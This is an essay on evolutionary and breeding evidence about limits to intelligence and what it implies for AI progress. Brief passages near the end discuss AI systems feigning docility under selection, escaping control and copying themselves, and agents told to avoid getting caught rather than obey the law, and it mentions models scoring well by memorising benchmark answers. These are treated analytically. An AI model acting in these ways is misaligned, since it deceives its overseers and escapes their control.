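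Unlike the other limits, signal delay would affect any physical mind. A nerve fibre that carries signals at 10 metres per second needs 15 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres, roughly the length of a human brain. Doubling the brain's volume makes it about 26 per cent longer, so the same crossing takes 19 milliseconds. Thicker fibres are faster but take up more room, which makes the brain larger again. Folding can help by bringing distant regions closer together. In 15 milliseconds, a signal in an optical fibre travels about 3,000 kilometres, so a machine could be much larger than a brain and have the same delay.

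The last candidate is weak fitness returns, meaning that greater problem-solving ability did not bring enough extra children. This seems the most important because it determines how much the other brakes matter. Hominins with small brains did surprisingly well. Barras reports that some *Homo erectus* at Gona in Ethiopia made sophisticated stone axes 1.6 million years ago with brains less than half the size of ours. *Homo floresiensis*, with a brain of about 425 cubic centimetres, survived in Indonesia until roughly 50,000 years ago.

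Modern conditions offer a rough test of whether energy and childbirth were the only things holding intelligence back. Hospitals have made birth much safer, and few people in rich countries struggle to find another 40 kilocalories, so if those were the only constraints, selection should now be pushing intelligence upwards. Instead, the genetic variants linked to schooling and test scores are becoming slightly rarer, because people who carry more of them have fewer children. Low reproductive benefits limit what selection will favour, but they have no bearing on how intelligent a mind could be.

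### Bostrom's headroom argument

Bostrom suggests that humans are probably about the least intelligent species able to start a technological civilisation, because technology develops much faster than biological evolution. If intelligence rises gradually until some species can just manage to build a civilisation, that species will have built it long before evolution can make its members much cleverer.

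The figures for brain growth fit this well. At the average rate that DeSilva and colleagues estimate for most of the past 1.5 million years, brain volume would increase by only 0.4 per cent in 10,000 years, which is roughly the time people took to go from the first farms to computers.

The weak point is the assumption that civilisation began as soon as people were capable of it. *Homo sapiens* had existed for well over 200,000 years before anyone farmed. Those early people may already have been capable and lacked only a stable climate, a larger population or enough accumulated knowledge, in which case evolution had plenty of time to raise their intelligence past the minimum civilisation requires. Alternatively, a later change in the brain that left no trace in brain volume may have made people capable. The second possibility fits Bostrom's argument better, but nobody knows which is right.

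That long wait also supports the critics' best reply, which is that the returns to intelligence had run out. At the earlier rate, brains should have grown by about 14 per cent in 300,000 years. Both sides of the dispute over recent shrinkage agree that they did not grow during the Pleistocene part of that period. People lived in deserts, forests and tundra during that time, and none of these environments led to a lasting increase.

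Selection can stop enlarging a brain while another gram would still add ability, so the halt in brain growth is good evidence that a larger brain no longer improved a forager's overall fitness. It would be evidence of a limit on intelligence only if the drawbacks of a larger brain had stayed negligible, and they clearly had not, since the brain uses a fifth of the body's energy. Brains can also improve without getting larger. The rise in cognitive scores before 2,000 years ago, if it reflects ability at all, happened while brains were staying the same size or shrinking.

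The variation in intelligence among living people also counts against the critic. If humans had reached a biological limit, the average person would be close to the best that human genes can produce. Yet many people are far more able than average, and genes account for some of the difference. Deliberate selection could in principle use that variation even where natural selection does not.

Bostrom's argument also has a gap, because being near the bottom of a range does not show how wide the range is. Someone who has only just passed an exam is near the pass mark whether the highest possible score is one mark above it or a thousand. The slowness of nerve signals is better evidence of a wide range, because a different physical design could make signals millions of times faster.

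## How far selection on a measured trait can go

Plant and animal breeders have spent more than a century finding out how far selection on inherited variation can change a trait. A breeder picks something measurable, such as a chicken's weight at eight weeks, and chooses parents by it for decades. Natural selection seldom favors the same change for that long, and it works against any change that makes an animal worse at surviving. Breeders provide food and protection from predators, so they can push a trait past the point where selection in the wild would have stopped. If traits usually stop increasing in nature because further increases add little to fitness, breeders should be able to push them far beyond the natural range.

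### The arithmetic of repeated selection

Suppose a trait has a heritability of 0.5 and a breeder uses the top 10 per cent of each generation as parents. If the trait is normally distributed, these parents average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. By the breeder's equation, their offspring keep half of that advantage and average about 0.88 standard deviations above the old mean.

The next gain is smaller because parents who all come from the top are more alike genetically than the population was, so their families differ less from one another. If very many genes affect the trait, the second generation gains about 0.73 standard deviations and each later one about 0.70. The gain levels off there because each parent passes on a random half of its genes, which keeps producing differences between siblings. Over ten generations, the total gain is about 7.2 standard deviations. In the original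 population, fewer than one animal in a trillion would have been that far above average.

A slower loss comes from small numbers. When only a few dozen animals breed, some gene versions vanish by chance and others reach every member of the population, after which selection has nothing to choose between. Geneticists describe the speed of this loss with the effective population size, Nₑ, the number of parents in an idealised population that would lose variation equally fast. Each generation loses a fraction 1/(2Nₑ) of its variation. If the gain starts at R and shrinks by that fraction each time, the total is

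R × [1 + (1 − 1/2Nₑ) + (1 − 1/2Nₑ)² + …] = 2Nₑ × R

Hill gives the same limit on how far selection can move a population using only its initial variation. With an effective population size of 30 and a gain of 0.70, the limit is 42 standard deviations, and half of that response occurs in the first 41 generations.

Mutation then keeps the gains from stopping. Hill puts the new variation at roughly 0.1 per cent of heritability per generation, and it accumulates. Once mutation adds variation as fast as it is lost, a population with an effective size of 30 could gain about 0.07 standard deviations per generation indefinitely, and one of 250 could gain about 0.4. Both figures assume that the mutations have no other harmful effects, but many do.

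Mutation alone can produce a response to selection. *Estimation, effectiveness and opportunities of long term genetic improvement* (Hill, 2008) describes an experiment that began with mice so inbred that they had almost no genetic differences. After 50 generations of selection for high or low weight, the heavy and light lines differed by about 20 per cent of the average weight.

### Maize, chickens and mice

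The longest of these experiments began in Illinois in 1896, when researchers started selecting maize for the oil and protein in its kernels. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection* gives the results after 100 generations. The best-known animal experiment began in Virginia in 1957. Researchers crossed seven partly inbred lines of White Plymouth Rock chickens, then bred one line for high weight at eight weeks and another for low weight. The starting weight below comes from *Haplotype Purging after Relaxation of Selection in Lines of Chickens* (Yang, Zan and colleagues, 2020), and the later weights come from *Intestinal Microbiota and Host Cooperate for Adaptation as a Hologenome*. Hill's 2008 review supplies the figures for mice and for broilers, which are chickens raised for meat.

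| Population | Trait | Duration | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize, high-oil line | Oil in the kernel | 100 generations | 4–6% | 20% |
| Maize, high-protein line | Protein in the kernel | 100 generations | 8–12% | 32% |
| Virginia chickens, heavy line | Male weight at 8 weeks | 56 generations | 878 g | 1,848 g |
| Virginia chickens, light line | Male weight at 8 weeks | 56 generations | 878 g | 130 g |
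| Commercial broilers | Weight at 8 weeks | 44 years | 0.81 kg | 3.95 kg |
| Mice | Young per litter | 122 generations | 10 | 20 |

The high-oil maize was still improving at an almost steady rate after a century, although the researchers typically kept only about 30 plants as parents. The low-oil line stopped because oil content cannot fall below zero. Variation remained, since reverse selection worked quickly when the researchers tried it after 48 generations. According to *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*, at least 50 regions of the genome contributed to the difference between the high and low lines, and none accounted for more than 2 per cent of it.

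Siegel and Honaker (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism for juvenile body weight in chickens*, report that after 67 generations the Virginia lines differed more than tenfold in weight and no longer overlapped. The heavy line's own increase was much smaller than tenfold. By generation 56 it had roughly doubled its weight, while the light line had shrunk to about a seventh of its starting weight.

Commercial breeders increased chickens' weight much more than the long laboratory experiments did. To measure their progress, researchers reared modern broilers beside birds from a population unselected since 1957. They attributed at least 80 per cent of the nearly fivefold difference in weight to genes and the rest to better feed. Hill notes that commercial breeders select more intensely than the experimenters did, and usually from larger populations.

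Racehorses are a reason not to generalise from these results. Hill reports that winning times in the Kentucky Derby have hardly changed since about 1950, and the record dates from 1973. Yet owners pay heavily to breed from winners, and geneticists have estimated the heritability of racing ratings at almost 50 per cent. Greyhound times show a similar pattern.

Hill admits he doesn't know why horses stopped getting faster. The founding population was small, but two centuries of mutation should have added new variation. He thinks a physiological limit is unlikely because cheetahs run faster and genes determine physiology. He prefers the idea that every new mutation affecting speed makes a horse slower, but calls that explanation weak too. Trotting horses did improve, cutting their times over a fixed distance by about 5 per cent in 20 years.

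Perhaps weight and oil content are easier to raise than running speed because a body can increase them by putting more of its food into one kind of tissue, whereas running fast requires the heart, lungs, muscles and legs to work well together. Intelligence might resemble either kind of trait.

### The costs of selecting for one trait

Selection for production has often damaged traits that breeders did not select for. Dairy cows gave more and more milk during the second half of the twentieth century, but Hill cites estimates that their fertility fell by about 1 per cent a year. *TCF21 is related to testis growth and development in broiler chickens* lists lameness, reduced fertility, weaker resistance to infection and fluid build-up in the abdomen among the side effects of breeding chickens for rapid growth. The parents of broilers carry the same genes for growth. According to *Impact of In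 Ovo Leptin Injection and Dietary Protein Levels*, the hens have a nearly insatiable appetite and, if allowed to eat freely, become obese and lay fewer eggs. Farmers therefore ration their food, which leaves the hens hungry.

The Virginia researchers also tested what happens when selection stops. In generation 44 they started new lines from the heavy and light birds and let them mate at random. Nine generations later, males from the unselected heavy line averaged 1,456 grams, compared with 1,712 grams in the line still under selection. The unselected line had lost almost a third of the weight gained since 1957. Males from the unselected light line were about 50% heavier than those still selected for low weight. Yang and colleagues found 11 regions of the genome where gene versions favoured by the breeders had become rarer once selection ended. Chance may explain some of these changes, but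 the pattern suggests that natural selection was removing versions that harmed health or reproduction.

Breeders can repair some of this damage by measuring it and selecting against it. After leg problems became common in broilers, breeders began selecting for sound legs as well as weight. Hill compares three commercial lines from 2005 with unselected birds descended from the same stock in 1972. The modern birds weighed more than twice as much at six weeks, and 75 per cent of them had good leg health, compared with 68 per cent of the unselected birds. Mortality was similar in the two groups. Growth and strong legs were therefore compatible, at least to that extent, but breeders got both only after they began selecting for leg health.

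### Hsu's argument about human intelligence

In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), the physicist Stephen Hsu applies the breeders' reasoning to people. He argues that gene versions already in the human population could combine to produce a person as far beyond John von Neumann as von Neumann was beyond the average. This claim bears on whether humans are near a biological ceiling, even if no one ever breeds or edits people.

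Suppose N places in the genome affect intelligence equally, and at each of them a fraction p of people carry an unfavourable version. For simplicity, give each person one copy of every gene. The average person then carries Np unfavourable versions, and the standard deviation is √(Np(1 − p)). If the effects simply add, replacing all the unfavourable versions would raise intelligence by

Np / √(Np(1 − p)) = √(Np / (1 − p))

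standard deviations. The result depends on both N and p:

| Number of variants | 10% carry the unfavourable version | 50% carry it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 33 | 100 |

Hsu estimates that there are about 10,000 genetic variants and calculates a possible gain of 100 standard deviations, which he equates with an IQ of over 1,000 in Nautilus' *Don’t Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*. But his calculation leaves out the variants' frequency, and he also reports that most of them seem to be rare. With his own illustrative frequency of 10 per cent, the gain would be 33 standard deviations.

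The estimate of 10,000 is rough as well. Hsu compared the DNA of several thousand people and found about 40 extra genetic differences for each standard deviation of difference in ability. Even after averaging over many pairs of people, the noise was equivalent to 50 to 100 differences, which is larger than the signal. He concludes that the number of variants is probably not much above 10,000, since a much larger number would have produced a clear signal.

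Hsu's main conclusion still holds after these corrections. He places von Neumann at perhaps 6 standard deviations above average, and even the lowest figure in the table is higher than that. Unequal effects would reduce all four figures, but only very unequal effects would bring them all down to 6. The argument therefore depends much less on the number of variants than on whether their effects keep adding up.

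### Whether the effects keep adding up

Hsu has good evidence that genetic effects roughly add within the normal range. The correlation between relatives' test scores rises almost in proportion to the genes they share, from 0.47 for siblings raised together to 0.82 for identical twins. Dairy breeders also predict milk yield successfully by adding up thousands of small genetic effects.

He gives a further reason to expect this pattern. If two unfavourable versions are each carried by 10 per cent of people, only 1 per cent carry both, so an interaction between them has little influence on the population. Differences between people will therefore look additive even if the underlying biology involves many interactions. But this weakens the extrapolation, because additive differences among living people are then poor evidence about people with very unusual combinations of genes. Hill similarly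 warns against inferring additive gene effects from additive variation.

In *Genetic architecture of intelligence from SNP distance measures*, Hsu supposes that an average person has about 1,000 unfavourable variants and a genius about 900. On those numbers, nearly everyone alive has between 900 and 1,100, and a person at the proposed maximum would have none. A straight line relating intelligence to the number of variants could fit the whole living population very well even if reducing the number below 700 brought no further benefit. The possible gain would then be 10 standard deviations instead of 33.

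Some traits have stayed close to the straight line through a great deal of selective breeding. Hsu quotes the geneticist James Crow's calculation that the high-oil and low-oil maize lines ended up 32 of the original standard deviations apart. When researchers crossed the two lines, the genetic regions responsible still had essentially additive effects. The genetics of the Virginia chickens are more complicated. *Scientists hone in on genetics behind chicken weight adaptation* (2017) describes a closer look at seven regions that affected weight. Only two contained a single well-defined source of the effect, while the others contained several neighbouring variants or interactions between genes. Even so, the heavy line kept getting heavier for decades.

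These results show that simple addition can hold far outside the original range, so the length of Hsu's extrapolation is not enough reason to dismiss it. But they do not show that simple addition holds for human intelligence, and the racehorses suggest that a heritable trait can stop responding to selection for reasons geneticists do not understand.

### Side effects and the race-car objection

The biologist PZ Myers objected that 10,000 variants must affect much more than intelligence. He compared Hsu to a novice car designer who chooses every component for speed, including the seats and the steering, and ends up with a car nobody would want to drive. The blogger Scott Alexander found this objection plausible in theory but hard to reconcile with the data in *Myers’ Race Car Versus The General Fitness Factor* (Slate Star Codex, 2016).

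Alexander cites evidence that more intelligent people tend to be healthier, whereas a trade-off between intelligence and health should make them less healthy. Someone with an IQ of 115 is about 20 per cent more likely to reach the age of 76 than someone with an IQ of 100, and one study attributed most of the link between intelligence and lifespan to shared genes. People with higher scores also tend to be taller and fitter and to have less heart disease. Some of these links may come from income or upbringing.

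The positive correlations count against steep trade-offs within the normal range, but they do not rule out severe ones beyond it. Alexander gives the example of ten genes, each with one version that helps protect the heart and another that raises intelligence. Someone with the intelligence version of one gene still has nine protecting the heart, and doctors might never notice the difference, but someone with all ten intelligence versions could have serious heart problems. He thinks it is reasonable to extrapolate to an IQ of 150, because some healthy people already have one, but he is much less sure about 300.

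The broilers make this worry more credible. A slightly heavier chicken is often just a healthy one, but after decades of selection for growth, broiler hens cannot safely eat as much as they want. Their history also shows that breeders can select against a side effect if they notice it early enough.

### Why free gains can remain unused

Another objection is that a variant that raised intelligence without any drawback should already have spread to everyone. Alexander considers one variant Hsu cited, which adds about 0.3 IQ points. About a fifth of Europeans and a similar share of Japanese people carry two copies of the same version, so its frequency has apparently changed little since their ancestors separated. He infers that neither version can have an overwhelming advantage.

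That is right, but a real advantage can still be small. Suppose 15 extra IQ points brought 5 per cent more surviving children, which is much stronger selection than the ancient DNA suggests. A variant that adds 0.3 points would then bring 0.1 per cent more. If a fifth of people have two copies, the variant makes up about 45 per cent of all copies of the gene. Selection of that strength would need about 2,400 generations, or 60,000 years, to raise that share to 90 per cent. So even a variant with no drawbacks could take tens of thousands of years to spread through the population, simply because its benefit was small.

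Conditions may also have changed, so that a variant that was harmful overall when foragers were short of food is now beneficial overall. Alexander suggests that some variants help people who have one copy but harm those with two, as the sickle-cell allele does. He doubts this explains much, because the children of exceptionally able people should then have high rates of genetic disease, and they do not.

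Another possibility is that intelligence varies because people carry different numbers of harmful mutations, which selection removes about as fast as new ones appear. This balance may explain very rare variants but not the ones in Hsu's estimate. A given letter of human DNA mutates roughly once in 100 million births. If a mutation reduced its carriers' number of children by only 0.01 per cent, selection would still keep its frequency to about 1 in 10,000. Hsu's typical variants have frequencies of 10 to 20 per cent, about a thousand times higher, which weak selection and changing conditions explain better.

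Farm animals show how much variation natural selection can leave unused. According to Hsu, wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while modern hens lay almost one a day, which probably no wild chicken ever did. Natural selection had millions of years to produce such a bird, but a hen in the jungle would gain little from laying more eggs than she could hatch and protect. Similarly, the fact that natural selection has not made people more intelligent is weak evidence that human genes could not make them so.

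### Predicted merit and real results

A breeder who wants a better animal has to select on a proxy, a measurable trait that stands for what the breeder wants. Weight at eight weeks is a proxy for a chicken's profitability, and early breeders who relied on it also got fatter birds. By 1991 fat made up 15.3 per cent of a broiler carcass, compared with 9.4 per cent in unselected birds. Breeders then selected against fat too, and over the next ten years the gap narrowed slightly while weight kept rising.

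A test score is a proxy for problem-solving ability. Suppose 70 per cent of the genetic variation in a score comes from variants that improve problem-solving, and 30 per cent from unrelated variants that only make people more patient with tests. Gains from selection on the score would split in the same proportions, so 14 points of a 20-point rise would come from better problem-solving. If the variation in problem-solving were exhausted first, the score would keep rising through patience alone, and nobody could tell from the score that problem-solving had stopped improving.

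IQ ranks people against each other, so it stops making sense far outside the human range. Only about one person in a billion would be 6 standard deviations above the average, and there is nobody to calibrate a score of 1,000 against. Hsu's calculation counts favourable genetic variants, but calling the result "IQ" makes it sound like a measured ability.

Since 2010 dairy breeders have used DNA tests to choose bulls before their daughters produce any milk. Choices' *After a decade of genomic testing are milk yields being impacted* reports that predicted milk merit among American bulls has since grown twice as fast as before, while growth in the average cow's yield has barely changed. Feed, weather and management also affect yields, so they could be hiding a real genetic gain.

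Adding DNA data improved predictions of merit, though by less than breeders expected. In an early test that Hill describes, it should have raised the correlation between predicted and actual merit from 0.35 to 0.69, but the observed correlation rose from 0.32 to between 0.56 and 0.58.

AI developers face the same difficulty when they choose between models or training methods by benchmark score. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for models to fix, was for some time a standard measure of programming ability. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. On such tests, a model that remembers the expected answer can score higher than one that solves the problem properly, so selecting for higher scores may favour memory over programming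 skill.

An ability can keep growing after a benchmark for it stops being informative. Models, for example, continued to improve at programming on newer tests. Developers can replace such a benchmark, much as chicken breeders added fat and leg health to their targets, but someone must first notice the gap between the benchmark and the ability. That requires a second measure that nobody has been selecting on.

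The breeding record therefore gives good reason to expect a measured trait to keep rising far beyond its starting range, provided that the population has variation and the target stays fixed for long enough. People have the variation, but a hundred human generations would take at least 2,500 years, and the direction of selection on schooling can reverse within a lifetime. Forecasts about abilities that aren't measured need separate evidence, because selecting cows for milk also made them harder to breed.

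## Does evolution's record carry over to machines?

Breeders and AI developers both decide what to keep by measuring it, whereas nobody decided which hominins would have children. AI development also differs from evolution in how changes arise, what each generation inherits and which resources run short:

| | Evolution of brains | Development of AI |
|---|---|---|
| What selection favours | Surviving offspring | Test scores, usefulness, sales |
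| Where changes come from | Random mutation and the reshuffling of genes | Researchers' ideas and automatic adjustment during training |
| What each generation inherits | Genes and some learned behaviour | Code, data, methods and copies of trained models |
| What limits growth | Food, childbirth, the length of childhood | Chips, electricity, money, data, researchers' time |

The second row probably matters most. A modern neural network contains billions of adjustable numbers. After each batch of examples, the training program calculates whether a small increase in each number would make the network's errors larger or smaller, then adjusts all the numbers at once. Each trial in natural selection provides much less information. If an animal leaves three surviving young and its neighbour leaves two, nothing identifies which genes made the difference.

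AI generations are also shorter than human ones, which last about 25 years. Between September 2024 and June 2026, thirteen models held the record on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI, with a new record every seven or eight weeks on average. Evolution's main advantage was the number of trials. Natural selection acted on whole populations of animals for hundreds of millions of years, while a laboratory can afford few full-sized training runs.

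### Whether engineers find each step easier

Yudkowsky's fossil argument, that hominin brains kept improving at a steady pace, is about natural selection. To apply it to machines, his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* adds the premise that engineers, unlike natural selection, can picture a whole design and correct its faults before they build anything. He infers that engineers should be able to match any improvement evolution produced with no more effort, and that each level of intelligence should be easier for them to reach, although evolution had a very long head start.

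Yudkowsky gives the example of the freely rotating wheel, which is highly efficient but has evolved only a handful of times. One turns inside ATP synthase, the molecule that makes most of a cell's chemical fuel. Wheels are rare because an unfinished wheel is seldom useful, and selection cannot favour a part for what it might later become. Yudkowsky also asks readers to imagine car engines that improve as genes do. Each 2 per cent improvement since the Model T would have had a 4 per cent chance of adoption and taken a thousand generations to spread.

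The premise also makes hard steps less important. Complex cells may have taken a billion years and a great deal of luck to evolve, but engineers have had no comparable trouble making complicated things out of complicated parts. Yudkowsky notes that self-replication is an exception. Life began with it, but engineers had not built a fully self-replicating system when he wrote. The premise is therefore a sensible rule of thumb that may fail for some problems.

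A forecast of speed needs more than an upper bound, because a curve that lies below another can have any shape. Suppose engineers take eighty years to build a machine as capable as *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky says he would be astonished if they then needed another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*, since evolution spent hundreds of millions of years on the first stage and less than two million on the second. He thinks it unlikely that the first stage would be vastly easier for engineers than for evolution and the second only slightly easier, because nothing in the evidence suggests it and because humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain structures. He argues that engineers who could build those shared structures should be able to add what distinguishes humans.

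The history of AI suggests that machines gain abilities in a different order from animals. Animals could see hundreds of millions of years before humans played chess. Computers reached these abilities in the opposite order. One beat the world chess champion in 1997, about fifteen years before programs could reliably recognise everyday objects in photographs. By 1988, Moravec had already remarked that it was easier to make a computer play draughts than to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. Language models later learned from human text to write essays and programs, without first matching the ability of a lizard or a chimpanzee to live in the physical world.

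Yudkowsky allowed for something like this in a footnote, writing that if the second stage turned out to be slow, engineers must have found a way to match *Homo erectus* at most tasks without building anything like one. Modern AI fits that description better than it fits the cake analogy. Engineers can probably reach whatever evolution reached, but evolution's speed from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* is a poor guide to how fast they will progress.

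### Extending a trend or modelling its causes

A forecaster could avoid this problem by ignoring brains and extending a measured trend in technology. Yudkowsky objects to this with the Lucas critique, an argument from economics. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, so governments seemed able to lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. But when the US Federal Reserve stopped restraining inflation, employers and workers came to expect it, and the old relationship shifted. In 1976 Robert Lucas concluded that anyone predicting the effects of a new policy should model the causes of a trend, because the policy may change those causes.

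Yudkowsky applies this to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He once asked Kurzweil why his chart showed the law continuing unchanged after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would provide the inventions needed to keep the law going. Yudkowsky thinks this reverses cause and effect. Engineers produce the doublings, so engineers who think faster should produce them sooner. If human researchers double computing speed every 18 months, and the researchers then run on the new computers, the next doubling takes 9 months and the one after that 4.5. The whole infinite series takes 36 months. He does not believe that figure, but he thinks progress would become much faster.

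Hanson defended the use of measured trends in a 2008 exchange of blog posts, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). He thinks it is far too easy to invent new theories about the distant future, so forecasters should use ideas that have already worked on familiar problems. For growth, he says, these ideas come mainly from economics. He compares the prediction of an intelligence explosion to a business plan in which sales start slowly and then soar. It is always possible to build a model in which that happens, but very few companies grow that way. Economies already contain many feedback loops, and these have not usually made growth accelerate for long. Cheaper transport, for example, creates larger markets, which support more specialised firms, some of which improve transport.

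Yudkowsky asked which ideas, tested before humans existed, would have predicted what humans later did. Hanson conceded that an observer at that time might not have had enough evidence to predict it well. His approach will therefore miss some of the largest changes. But he counts only three great jumps in growth over the last few million years, so a forecaster who predicts another every time a new feedback loop appears will nearly always be wrong.

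AI progress has already provided a modest test. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from nearly 40 benchmarks into one score, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Globaia, which republishes the data, explains that the scale is set by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Because this scale is arbitrary, only the differences between scores are meaningful. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards.

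Extending the old trend from April 2024, when the best of the leading models scored about 128, would have given a forecast of about 145 for June 2026. The actual record was 162. The error of about 17 points is almost as large as the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Progress sped up around the time that reasoning models arrived and developers began to use more reinforcement learning. Lucas would have expected the trend to change, because its causes had changed. But the old trend would still have given the right direction, and no one could have worked out the new rate from the Lucas critique alone.

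### Culture and learning that survives death

Yudkowsky and others also use human history as evidence for a sudden jump in AI abilities. Human brains have changed little in ten thousand years, while human power over the world has grown enormously. Some AI researchers expect a similar "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly outgrow the methods its developers use to control it. In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that human history gives no reason to expect this.

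His argument starts with the fact that animals learn throughout their lives, but most of what they learn is lost when they die. If a brain makes two small updates a second for 20 years, it makes more than a billion updates in a generation, while natural selection adjusts the species' genes only once. If culture preserves just one ten-thousandth of what people learn, knowledge still accumulates about 100,000 times faster than genetic change. On this account, human progress accelerated because culture began to preserve a large amount of learning that would otherwise have been lost.

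AI developers do not waste learning on that scale. They use most of their computing to train a few large models and very little to search through millions of short-lived ones. Pope therefore sees no small change that could bring a comparable gain by ending such waste. He accepts that AI progress could still become very fast, for instance if AI systems do AI research or collect their own training data. But developers can study those mechanisms directly, without an analogy to apes.

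The anthropologist Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) collects much of the evidence for the importance of culture. In one experiment he describes, psychologists gave the same tests to apes and to children aged about two and a half. The children were no better than chimpanzees at most problems about space, quantity and causes, but they were far better at learning from a demonstration. Henrich also describes European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies in the Australian interior and ate nardoo, a fern that Aboriginal people there knew how to prepare safely. The explorers had plenty of nardoo but wasted away because they did not know the full method. Their brains were as good as anyone's, but they lacked knowledge that had taken many generations to build up.

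Hanson also thinks that culture was the main human advantage, and that it brings only small benefits until a species has enough of it. That would explain how humans pulled ahead suddenly without a much better brain design.

A reply to Pope, *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, accepts that culture mattered but disputes his explanation. Animals already had ways to pass on more than genes. Parents teach, the young imitate them, mothers transmit microbes and hormones, and beavers leave dams. In parts of the monkey brain, about 10 per cent of neurons fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another perform it, which suggests that monkeys are well equipped to imitate. If animals already had these ways to pass things on, and stood to gain so much from using them, it is odd that evolution left them almost unused.

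The reply suggests that ancestral humans lacked something worth transmitting. Its example is a magic spell only 128 bits long that raises fitness by 50 per cent. Any ape could pass on such a short message, but somebody has to discover it first. Culture may have begun with a discovery of that kind and then become a second evolutionary search, which found fire, language and trade much faster than genes could have. That start could have been abrupt, and perhaps something similar could happen among AI systems. One reader answered that animals had no way to pass on general knowledge before symbolic language existed. That is a fair defence of Pope, though language itself could be the short, sudden discovery that the reply describes.

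Henrich's experiment with children does not settle this. Humans have lived with culture for perhaps ten thousand generations, so children may be good at learning from others because culture gave good learners an evolutionary advantage. The reply compares this ability to the harmlessness of chihuahuas, which resulted from domestication rather than causing it.

Pope's claim about AI also has a gap. As the reply points out, GPT-4 did not retain a new idea from one conversation to the next. Developers can save notes from a conversation or train later models on the results, but much of what a model works out while in use has been lost. Pope may be right that training wastes little learning, but he may have overlooked how much is wasted when people use the finished models. If developers found an efficient way for a model to learn from the work of all its copies, its abilities might rise quickly.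 Human history is a good reason to look for such gains, but only experiments on AI can measure them.

### Natural selection among AI systems

In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day rule the world. A modern version of his idea treats AI systems as organisms that evolve. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that they meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: developers produce many different systems, later systems resemble earlier ones, and people copy the successful ones more often. Since an AI generation could in principle last minutes, millions of generations could pass within a human lifetime.

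Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfishness. Suppose one company instructs its AI agent never to break the law, while a competitor instructs its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options and will sometimes earn more, so other companies will copy it. Selection could also favour intelligence while weakening human control. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of AI systems that help people build more intelligent successors whose workings people understand less well.

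Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI meets the three conditions but reject the conclusion. Dog breeding meets them too, yet it has produced many gentle and obedient dogs, because breeders kept aggressive ones from reproducing. We would expect selfishness from blind selection, where nobody controls which individuals reproduce. Developers control which AI systems have successors, so domestication is the better comparison. AI inheritance also differs from animal inheritance. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so most new variation comes from designers, and companies borrow ideas from one another or redesign a system completely.

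Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since people also breed fighting dogs, and an army might select AI systems for their ability to kill. Market competition could also produce results that no developer wants. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition made flying safer, because passengers avoid dangerous airlines. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has far more uses and its developers do not fully understand how it works.

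An AI system that understood how developers were selecting it could also pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich object that such a system would already have to be selfish, which is what the argument is supposed to explain. This is a reasonable objection to Hendrycks, but it should not reassure developers much, because the selfishness could have a cause other than selection. They agree with Hendrycks that blind selection could begin if systems escaped human control and copied themselves, and they think this would be very dangerous.

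A forecast of intelligence also depends on whether buyers will keep paying for more of it. Suppose a cheap model answers 95 per cent of customers' questions correctly at 1 cent each, and a more accurate one answers 97 per cent correctly at 10 cents each. If a wrong answer costs the company 50 cents, the average total cost per question is 3.5 cents with the cheap model and 11.5 cents with the more accurate one. If a wrong answer costs $50, the averages are $2.51 and $1.60, and the more accurate model becomes the less expensive choice.

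AI companies sell both more capable models and cheaper ones. In July 2026 Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which scores 145 on Epoch AI's index, slightly less than OpenAI's o3 scored 15 months earlier. The market therefore favours greater ability for some tasks and lower prices for others. Similarly, most animals do well with small brains. Unlike evolution, however, leading AI developers also pursue greater ability for its own sake, and can pay for it with investors' money before it brings in revenue.

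### Harder problems and better researchers

Continued growth also depends on how difficult further improvements are to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. Drug companies produced more than 40 approved drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Research on chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies kept employing more people and spending more. Thorstad argues that better researchers cannot avoid this decline, because the problems themselves get harder.

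Yudkowsky expects AI self-improvement to be self-reinforcing, and compares it to the chain reaction in the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. When each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, the reaction doubled every two minutes. If the average had been below 1, the reaction would have died out. Similarly, AI self-improvement would sustain itself only if each improvement made at least one more of the same size possible.

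Thorstad's figures for chips allow a rough comparison of the two effects. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21.5 times. The research needed for each doubling therefore grew by a factor of

18^(1/21.5) ≈ 1.14

or about 14 per cent. Now suppose that computers do the research, and that doubling their power doubles the amount of research done. Each doubling then takes only 57 per cent as long as the one before (1.14 / 2). The first takes 24 months, the next about 14 and the next about 8, and the whole series takes less than five years. But if doubling the computers' power adds only 10 per cent to the research, which is less than the 14 per cent needed, each doubling takes slightly longer than the last.

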